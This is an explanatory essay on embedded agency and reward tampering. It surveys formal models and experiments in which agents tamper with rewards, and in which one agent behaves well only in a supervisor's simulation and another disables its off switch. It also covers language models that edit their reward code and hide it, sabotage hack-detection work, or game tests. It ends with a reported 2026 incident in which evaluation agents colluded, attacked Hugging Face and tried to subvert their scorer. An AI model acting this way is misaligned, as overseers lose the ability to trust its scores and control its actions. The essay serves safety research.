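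Emmy is part of the real world she wants to change. Demski and Garrabrant argue that her environment is not a function of her action. Alexei can compare what the game would do for each button he might press, but Emmy will take only one action, and which one she takes is another fact about her world. It is therefore unclear what it means for her to choose an action that is better than the rest.

The black-box function $\mu$ avoids this difficulty because it has entries even for actions the agent never takes. A joint model of agent and environment, which Baltieri and colleagues define as taking no input from outside, may lack those entries. If a robot never covers its sensor, covering it has probability zero in the joint model, so the model doesn't include the reward that would have followed.

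Emmy is also smaller than her world, so she cannot store a complete model of it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes this for an agent simulated by its environment, and proves that the size of the agent's internal state limits its capacity. Considering only small worlds does not solve the problem. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only worlds needing at most $t$ steps of computation per turn. Simulating them all takes the predictor more than $t$ steps, so any world that contains the predictor also needs more than $t$. The predictor therefore assigns probability zero to every world in which it exists.

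### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that knows too much about itself can fail at even a trivial choice. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If it is certain that it will take the $5, then taking the $10 has probability zero, and calculating the expected payoff given that it takes the $10 means dividing by zero.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that reasons by proof. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default. Now consider this statement:

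> If the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0.

If the program found a proof of this statement, it would take the $5, which would make the statement true. The first half would clearly be true, and the second half would be true because, in logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The program can work this out, so it can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, it can then also prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, the program finds the proof and takes the $5.

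An agent that is slightly uncertain about its own behaviour often still misjudges the actions it rarely takes. Suppose a robot almost always turns left and believes it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged robot to do badly, so it expects turning right to go badly, and it keeps turning left for no good reason. Occasionally trying every action gives a robot real evidence in situations that recur, but it is a poor way to learn about actions the robot cannot undo, such as erasing its own reward program.

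### The Heating Up game

In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent's thinking changes its reward directly. A box holds ten prizes. The agent can take one with action P, or crack the box open and take all ten with action X. To work out how to do X, it has to reverse a hash, a scrambling function designed to be very hard to undo, which takes a lot of computation. A thermometer in the box measures the heat coming from the agent, and the box destroys its prizes if the agent gets too hot. The agent gets a reward of 1 for P and 10 for X if it stays cool, and 0 for either action if it overheats.

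No black-box environment can describe this game, because two programs with the same history can take the same action and get different rewards. If one takes P immediately and the other spends an hour on the hash before giving up and taking P, the first gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 0. But $\mu$ can give only one set of probabilities for that history and action, and giving each reward a probability of 1/2 would be wrong for both programs. A third program that already had the answer to the hash in memory could take X while still cool. The best reward an agent can get therefore depends on its program and hardware, and Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence does not account for either.

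The LessWrong reader benjyhirsch replied that the agent's computer could have heat sensors whose readings become part of its observations. The agent could then learn from experience what leads to heat, and if it rearranged its sensors, that change would show up in its observations too.

This partly works, because an agent that sees its temperature rising can predict that it will get no prize. But $\mu$ must also predict the temperature, which depends on how the agent has been computing and may differ between two programs that have taken the same actions. Knowing that it will get no prize also doesn't help an agent that cannot compute less. Soares replied that Legg and Hutter's measure has no "heat" channel from the agent to the environment. He wrote that even with such a channel, AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing time, would almost certainly fail because it cannot consider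 computing less for a few steps.

A designer could fix this game by making "think for at most one minute" an action. If that limit determined the heat, a black-box model would describe the game correctly. But the designer would have to know about the thermometer in advance, and would need a similar fix for every other side effect of computation. Soares wanted a more general measure of how well an agent does whenever its physical form matters, and nobody had one.

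The same thing could happen to a reward process. Suppose heat from the cleaning robot's processor sometimes flips a bit in the memory that stores its reward, changing a 0 to a 1. Training would then reinforce heavy computation, because high rewards would tend to follow it. The robot would be getting reward by interfering with its reward process, but a log of its actions would contain only ordinary sweeping and waiting.

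### When something overrides the agent's actions

The output channel can also fail, so that the agent chooses one action and its body carries out another. A supervisor might take over, a motor might break, or the agent might damage itself. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study such cases by adding one term to an MDP:

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$$

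This is the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ if the agent's policy is $\pi$. It can depend on the entire policy, so it can represent a supervisor who inspects the agent's neural network before letting it act. Langlois and Everitt compare three objectives that lead to the same behaviour in an ordinary MDP but not in this one.

The simplest objective is reward maximisation, which means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward. Evolution strategies do this by trying whole policies and favouring variations that earn more. They treat everything between the policy and its total reward as a black box. The overrides happen inside that box, so they affect a policy's score just as anything else in the environment does.

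Q-learning uses a different objective, called Bellman optimality. It looks for action values that satisfy

$$Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a) \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

This equation doesn't contain $P_A$, so its solution is the same with or without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to that solution if every action keeps being carried out in every state. When a supervisor substitutes another action, Q-learning credits the result to the action that was carried out. Its update then assumes that the agent can take the best available action at the next step. Q-learning therefore learns the effects of each action, but not that a supervisor may override the one the agent chooses.

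The remaining objective, policy value, replaces the maximum with the value of the next action under the agent's own policy. When actions can be overridden, "the next action" could mean the one the policy would have picked or the one carried out. Virtual SARSA, a version of the SARSA algorithm, uses the first and ends up ignoring overrides, as Q-learning does. Empirical SARSA uses the second, so it takes future overrides into account but ignores any override of its present action. Its equations do not always have a solution, but the algorithm converges if they do.

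Langlois and Everitt tested these algorithms in an environment where the agent first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns 1. In reality, these earn 2 and 3. Before the agent can act in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the flaw in simulation, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. The environment sends the agent to the setting it did not choose 10% of the time, so that it sees both. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column can be calculated from the rewards and the 10% rule.

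| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual SARSA | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical SARSA | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the task would earn an average reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy does better by behaving well in the supervisor's simulation and then exploiting the flaw in reality. It learned to do this without being given a model of the supervisor, because policies that behaved this way earned more reward. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual SARSA arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor keeps catching them and so learns that the reward function is flawed.

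But ignoring overrides is not always desirable. In another environment, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. In a third, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random. Q-learning and virtual SARSA left the off switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical SARSA and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A designer can get good behaviour in both cases by treating drunkenness as part of the environment's dynamics and the supervisor as an override. This works only if the modification to the agent's action depends on nothing about the policy except what it would do in the current state.

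*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) applies Langlois and Everitt's model to drones. It extends the model to agents that see only part of the state and adds a rule for when each supervisor hands control back. Both models represent overrides of an agent's actions, but neither describes a robot whose overheated chip has changed the policy itself.

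### Environments that can simulate the agent

An environment could also use a copy of the agent's policy to decide what percept to send. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) defines an "extended environment" that takes both the history and the agent as inputs. Such an environment can simulate the agent in a situation that never occurs and base the reward on what the agent would have done there.

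In one example, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. If there is a button, pressing it earns 1 and not pressing it earns −1. If there is no button, the environment simulates what the agent would do if there were one. An agent that would press it gets −1, and an agent that wouldn't gets 1. Whenever the agent sees a button, pressing it brings an immediate reward and has no later cost. Yet an agent that always presses averages

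$$0.25 \times 1 - 0.75 \times 1 = -0.5$$

per turn, while one that never presses averages 0.5. Alexander and colleagues ran four standard learning algorithms for 100,000 steps, and all of them had negative averages. Q-learning averaged −0.45, and Proximal Policy Optimization did best with −0.24. The agent's own actions on turns without a button make no difference to its reward, so an algorithm that looks for a connection between the two won't find one.

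Extended environments could help a designer prevent tampering. If the reward program shares a computer with the robot's policy, the program could run a copy of the policy to test whether the robot would cover its sensor given the chance. The program could then withhold reward from a robot that would, even one that had never done so. No function of the history can do this in general, because two robots with identical histories may differ in what they would do next. But the designer would have to choose the hypothetical situation well. The evolution strategy in Langlois and Everitt's experiment behaved well in the supervisor's simulation because it could distinguish the simulation from reality.

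This approach requires copies that behave exactly like the original. Alexander and colleagues ask that any two copies with the same training act identically within a single run of the program, which rules out agents that make independent random choices. Simulating a copy must also leave the original unchanged. In the formal definition, moreover, an agent is just a function from histories to actions. A program that takes P immediately and one that takes P after an hour of work on the hash are therefore the same agent, so even an extended environment cannot represent the Heating Up game. (In practice the environment gets the agent's code, so it could perhaps time how long a copy takes.)

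Alexander and colleagues also released a library of 25 extended environments as a rough test of self-reflection. The test is not yet convincing, because a very simple agent scored 0.76, higher than any of the standard algorithms. That agent takes the first action that has never led to punishment after the same observation. Alexander and colleagues attribute its success to the library's lack of sophistication.

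### An agent that its environment computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the channels altogether. Orseau and Ring begin by putting the agent's memory in the environment, as they had done with its code in their earlier argument about survival. The environment can change both the code and the memory, but an outside machine still does the agent's computing. Even this setup rules out an agent that does well in every environment, because for any agent there is an environment that recognises its code and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other agent 1.

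Changes to memory cause a different problem. If something rewrites the robot's record of past rewards, the robot may remember earning 1 for an action that earned 0. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit, Orseau says that an agent will generally find it difficult to notice such changes, and that the best policy may sometimes have to be random, whereas AIXI never needs a random policy.

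Orseau and Ring then remove the outside machine, so that the environment does the agent's computing as well. The agent is now a block of memory in the world. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of that block at step $t$, and let $\rho$ be the probability of its next contents given its past ones. A utility function $u$ scores each sequence of contents, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. The value of a sequence so far is

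$$V(\pi_1 \dots \pi_{t-1}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_1 \dots \pi_{t-1})\,\bigl[\gamma_t\, u(\pi_1 \dots \pi_t) + V(\pi_1 \dots \pi_t)\bigr]$$

The best agent is the initial program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length. The equation has no actions or percepts. If the program moves a robot's arm or reads a camera, that is part of how the world changes the memory block.

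This framework can represent the Heating Up game. A designer with an accurate $\rho$ would find that a program that works on the hash tends to win no prizes, and that a program that takes P immediately wins one prize. The framework also covers running out of time, damage, hardware upgrades and a reward program on the same chip. $\rho$ specifies the effects of changing the reward program, but the change does not affect $u$, which is part of the designer's calculation and need not be stored in the agent.

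But if $u$ depended only on the agent's own memory, a program could score well by filling that memory with the right contents. Orseau and Ring allow $\pi_t$ to cover the whole environment after the first step, so $u$ can score the world instead. The designer then has to find floors or diamonds in a complete description of the world, which is the problem of ontology identification again.

The framework also avoids the five-and-ten problem, because the designer compares initial programs from the outside and the agent doesn't have to consider actions it won't take. In that sense the designer has taken Alexei's place. The world is again a function, but its input is a whole program instead of an action. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that designers are part of the environment too.

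Soares objects that the framework requires a distribution $\rho$ that already describes our beliefs about the world, so it does little to explain how an agent inside the world should form them. AIXI has a formula for this, but Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that Orseau and Ring's framework has no equivalent, because it makes no assumptions about what the agent observes. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ".

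In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) think the framework probably captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Orseau answers in the interview that the aim was to be closer to the real world, not to make theorems easy to prove, and that people should blame the world for the difficulty. That is a fair defence of the equation as a statement of the designer's problem, but it doesn't answer Soares's question about how to solve that problem.

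### Agents that predict themselves

Recent work has mostly taken the less drastic approach of keeping actions and percepts but having the agent predict both. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct version, "joint AIXI", in which the agent's predictions allow for the same laws governing both its actions and its percepts. They proved that these predictions can fail even in a world where each percept copies the latest action, if the actions come in a sufficiently awkward order. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 solves this for deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

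They prefer a version of AIXI that uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that can answer questions about programs that use it. Standard AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses, because it is uncomputable and its hypotheses are computable. With the oracle, the agent and its hypotheses are equally powerful, so the agent can consider worlds that contain agents like itself.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for worlds with several agents. Its agents have beliefs about whole "universes" that include themselves as well as their surroundings, so an agent's own choice is evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent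 that treats its choice as separate from the world defects, but one of the paper's agents expects its copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates and gets more reward.

These agents' predictions are guaranteed to become accurate only if the true universe is among the ones they consider, a condition called a "grain of truth". Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles to meet this condition, so the ideal agent still has far more computing power than any real one. The universes it considers consist of actions and percepts, so a hot processor or an altered reward program appears in them only through its effects on what the agent does and perceives.

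### Is the agent model itself the problem?

Alex Flint, an independent AI safety researcher, argues that the agent model is powerful but that relying on it alone is a mistake. The model divides the world into a changing environment and an agent with a fixed decision procedure. People who use no other model may come to assume that any powerful AI must have a fixed decision procedure. They may then believe they have to solve every philosophical problem before handing control to it, and so overlook designs that people could keep changing. They may also neglect the sensors, motors and computer that carry out the procedure.

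An AI system that used the agent model to understand itself could make similar mistakes. If a hardware fault made it behave unexpectedly, it might look for the cause in its surroundings, since the model doesn't allow for a fault in the agent. For the same reason, it might not understand what a person trying to reprogram it was doing. A robot that shared a chip with its reward program could mistake a change to that program for a change in the room.

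Flint's complaint about fixed policies seems too broad. A policy can depend on the whole history, so a robot that learns from experience can still have one fixed policy, even while its neural network's weights change. The complaint does apply to changes that don't come through percepts, such as a person editing the robot's code. Flint doubts that one could simply allow for such changes, because many of the basic theorems of reinforcement learning would no longer hold. Flint has no replacement for the agent model and asks others to suggest one.

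Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar case from within the field. They object to the strict separation of agent and environment because people and animals constantly rearrange their surroundings to help themselves think. One example, taken from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and uses a notebook as his memory. They propose that agents should seek "coherence", a good fit between agent and environment, as well as reward, though their mathematical proposal is still a sketch. But a black-box model can include the notebook, since writing in it is an action and reading it is an observation. Their stronger point is that such habits are hard to learn from reward alone, because a note may not help until much later.

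The usual model has been very useful despite what it leaves out. Flint agrees that it suits a program playing Atari games and is a reasonable way to design a robot vacuum cleaner. Orseau, who helped devise the most radical alternative, calls it very useful in practice because it avoids so many real-world complications. He points out that it can even represent some dangers to the agent. If a robot's body counts as part of the environment, the robot can predict that it would receive no more percepts or rewards after an anvil fell on its body.

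Orseau considers the framework quite safe to use while the agent's "brain" is unbreakable, does not age and is unaffected by things like heat, drugs or magnetic fields. If any of these conditions fails, the agent may not compute as it assumes it will. When the reward program runs on the same processor, that program needs the same protection, including from the heat and memory use of the agent's own thinking.

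## Do trained AI systems interfere with their reward process?

Trained AI systems do interfere with their reward process when they can reach it and doing so increases their reward. Researchers have seen this in simulated worlds since 2020 and in language models more recently. However, much of the reported cheating by language models is reward gaming, which does not alter the scoring process. It is also often unclear whether a system cheated to get reward or repeated behaviour that training had strengthened. The usual term, "reward hacking", covers both gaming and tampering, whatever the motive.

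### Rewards stored in movable blocks

REALab, the DeepMind platform that Kumar and colleagues introduced, stores each reward as the distance between two blocks that the agent can move. Moving one block changes only the next reward reading, while moving the other shifts every later reading.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, used the platform to compare learning algorithms. In their main task, an agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can then stand on a sensor to unlock a room with a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent read ever differed by more than 10 from the number it should have received.

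An ordinary reinforcement learner tampered in 78% of episodes. It went straight to the blocks, carried them around and collected an average of only 1.0 from apples, compared with 14.8 for an agent that learned from a protected reward signal. The second agent had nothing to gain from disturbing the blocks, so the 6% of episodes in which it did so is probably about the rate of accidents.

The ordinary learner did tamper. It used a form of Q-learning, so it chose the actions that it estimated would bring the most observed reward, and in that limited sense it sought reward. But it had learned those estimates by trial and error. The experiment does not show that it understood what the blocks were for, or that it would have looked for another way to tamper if it had been unable to move them.

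Uesato and colleagues also tried punishing tampering. They trained a neural network to detect it, and the network detected all tampering by an ordinary agent that had never trained against the detector. They then used the detector to penalise a new agent and end its episodes early. This agent learned to turn back and forth between the blocks, moving each one a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and did so undetected in 46%.

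### How decoupled approval removes the incentive

In Uesato and colleagues' own solution, the agent learns from a supervisor who scores each action by how good its overall consequences will be, so the agent only has to maximise its next score. It then has no reason to set up later opportunities for tampering, but an agent standing next to a block can still gain by moving it now.

To remove that incentive too, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other. Learning changes only how likely the agent is to choose the action it asked about.

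Suppose a cleaning robot's supervisor scores sweeping 0.8 and covering the sensor 0, but covering the sensor adds 1 to whatever score the robot receives at that step. If the robot always asks about the action it carries out, it receives 0.8 for sweeping and 0 + 1 = 1 for covering, so it learns to cover the sensor. Now suppose it chooses the action it asks about independently of the action it carries out, and covers the sensor with probability $p$. Its average score is $0.8 + p$ when it asks about sweeping and $p$ when it asks about covering. Tampering raises both averages equally, so sweeping stays ahead by 0.8.

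The same thing happens in methods that adjust a policy directly. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true score for action $k$ in state $s$, and let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds. The average update to the policy is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\delta(s,k) + c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\bigr]$$

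The last term is a product because $c$ depends on the action the agent carried out, which is independent of $k$. Its second factor is always zero because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so any increase in some means an equal decrease in the rest. The average update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. If covering the robot's sensor instead fixed every score at 1, sweeping would lead by only $0.8(1-p)$. The robot would still learn in the right direction, but more slowly the more often it covered the sensor. The method could fail altogether if the agent persuaded its supervisor that covering sensors was a good idea, because that would raise the score for covering alone. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering break their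 assumption. The method also requires a supervisor who can foresee an action's long-term effects. In the experiments, the supervisor was a network that had already learned the task from protected rewards.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average reward from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learner with tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
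| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from using approval at all. Agents that learned from approval without decoupling gathered apples until they came close to a block, and then picked it up. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. It makes an agent indifferent to tampering rather than averse to it, so the agent still sometimes tampers by accident. The figures are averages over only two training runs per agent.

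### Language models and their graders

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and others at Anthropic tested whether a language model that learns minor tricks will go on to tamper with its reward. They trained the model on a series of tasks it could game. The early tasks rewarded it for agreeing with a user's politics, and a later one rewarded it for altering a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then gave it a new task in which it could edit a copy of the code that calculated its reward. In 32,768 trials, it raised its own reward 45 times (about 0.14%). In seven of those 45 trials, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model with no training on these tasks never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

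This was reward-function tampering. Training had never included this task, so the model was not repeating an act that had earned reward. It may have been extending a broader habit, such as editing any file that kept it from scoring well. Even training designed to encourage tampering produced it only occasionally.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers taught a model about several ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training where they knew the cheats would work. One cheat made the test program report success without running the tests, which is tampering. When the model began to cheat regularly, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations. For example, when asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. Telling the model during training that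 cheating was acceptable prevented most of this wider misbehaviour, although the model went on cheating.

Africa and Ting gave two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, a much easier way to control their reward. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic and summarised news articles in one sentence. Each model trained for 500 rounds under each of three conditions. In the "control" condition, an external measure of accuracy set the reward. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's grade was the reward.

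On summaries, Llama's reward in the selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it reached about 0.92 in the selfgrade condition, but it was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, where grades did not set the reward. Nothing in the honest condition rewarded accurate grading, so some overconfidence is unsurprising. Inflation was much lower for film reviews, at about 0.20 in the selfgrade condition. In the honest condition, it was around zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades in the selfgrade condition but still got 75% of the problems right.

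Africa and Ting call this wireheading. The term fits if the grade was supposed to be an accurate measurement, because the model then corrupted the information that its reward depended on. But the program used the grade as its designers intended, so one could also say the model gamed a bad reward function. The experiment provides little evidence about motive, because the training method, REINFORCE, strengthens whatever came before a high reward. It would favour high grades even in a model that did not represent the connection between grades and reward.

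### Are the models after the reward?

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes leading models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the set-up of a task to get impossibly high scores. METR, which evaluates AI models, does not think the models misunderstood the tasks, because when asked, they showed that they knew users did not want this behaviour and disavowed it. The behaviour could still be a habit that the models have despite knowing it is unwelcome.

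Such cases are hard to count. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reports in *Investigating reward hacking* that it could not produce high rates of reward hacking in any training run it could feasibly study. Many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts at a solution that contained bugs but passed because the tests were incomplete.

A direct test of motive needs cases where the grader rewards something other than what people want, because a model pursuing reward and a model pursuing what people want behave identically when the two agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, compare this problem to an agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin at the right-hand end of every level and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. They trained language models on invented documents that changed the models' beliefs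 about what the grader rewards, so that these beliefs conflicted with what users or developers wanted. They then measured how often the models acted on each.

They applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. According to the abstract in Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*, these versions often sided with the grader on coding and alignment tasks, and did so more as training went on. Because changing the belief changed the behaviour, this is much better evidence of reward-seeking than a high score. It counts against Alex Turner's prediction that ordinary training will not produce reward optimizers, but it does not settle the matter, because Turner also requires a system to try to influence the reward signal. A model can try to please its grader without interfering with it.

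In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied released models with fixed weights, so no new training could reinforce cheating during the experiments. Each programming problem came with one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could pass it only by writing code aimed at that test, which the instructions forbade. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the test still ran as written.

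When agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Adding a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted raised the number that cheated from 4 of 68 to 30 of 68. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These agents might have wanted acceptance for its own sake or read it as permission. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to copy a rejected cheat. Vaid suggests that acceptance acts as permission and that agents also learn how to cheat from the example. The effect lasted within a conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents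 that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

Models differed a great deal. With no accepted cheat in the record, 9% of agents running GPT-4.1 cheated, as did 17% of those running another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. A single accepted cheat in the record raised these shares to 86% and 58%, respectively. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat.

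However, how the models rank may depend on the setting. Vaid notes that Hu and others (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A model can also have a low rate of copying because it finds the cheat hard to carry out, but this is unlikely for Claude Opus 5.5, which identified the faulty test every time.

### The Hugging Face incident

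In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation spent days trying to deceive the program that scored them. In the evaluation, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, meant to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

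Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete as instructed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read about the benchmark and expected the scorer to check a record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way, so they worked on replacing the target software with an easier version, falsifying the record and interfering with the scoring. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how an agent had found its flag. According to OpenAI, none of this improved the agents' scores.

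Producing a flag by a shortcut is gaming, since the scorer would have accepted the flag. Falsifying the record would be input tampering if the scorer used the record, as the agents believed it did. Changing the scoring program would be reward-function tampering. METR found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed, though all of these entries looked like small tests. The OpenAI technical report says that none of the observed attempts altered the logs that graders and monitors ultimately see. The two accounts disagree unless they concern different records.

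Agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems. According to the technical report, one agent tried to make the evaluation load software that the agent controlled instead of the real target. This was an attempt to tamper with the test itself, because it would have let the agent complete its task without the intended break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the substitute. On July 19, other agents used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to a shared service, then took control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers.

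The agents' motives were mixed. They appeared to be seeking reward, because they reasoned at length about the scorer even though this was an evaluation, not training, and a high score would not have reinforced anything. But training had also reinforced similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it got access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings without authorisation during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident, and thinks this may have encouraged the later behaviour.

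Other evidence does not fit an agent that cares only about its own score. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to collect information about the scorer for other agents. A few believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. But METR also found that agents were generally inclined to help their peers, and OpenAI had trained the main model to collaborate. Some agents read the message board, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part.

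The investigation had limits that affect these conclusions. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist worked on it with two METR researchers, notes that it did not cover how training produced the behaviour. The investigators had too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

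### What the designers had treated as fixed

ExploitGym's designers expected an agent's actions to affect the target software and the answer it submitted. OpenAI's set-up treated the scoring system, the logs and the other agents' runs as fixed, but agents could reach some of these through services they shared.

This is consistent with the formal black-box model, because the true $\mu$ for one of these agents would include the effects of the message board and any route to the scorer. OpenAI was mistaken about what $\mu$ contained. But a designer who works only with $\mu$ has no variable for a scorer or a log, so nothing in the model would prompt them to check whether the agent can reach one.

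The evaluation also relied on every run being separate. Once agents could leave messages for one another, an agent's observations depended on what earlier agents had done, so two runs of the same task could take place in different environments. In Vaid's experiments, seeing one teammate's cheat accepted was often enough to change what an agent did. A model's score when it works alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves among other agents.

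The agents' efforts did not improve their final scores, so the scores could not have revealed the attack. OpenAI discovered the activity on its own systems through a security alert and then connected it to Hugging Face. It had not run its usual monitors, which read agents' reasoning, on these evaluations. When it later tested its current monitoring system on the records, it found that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.
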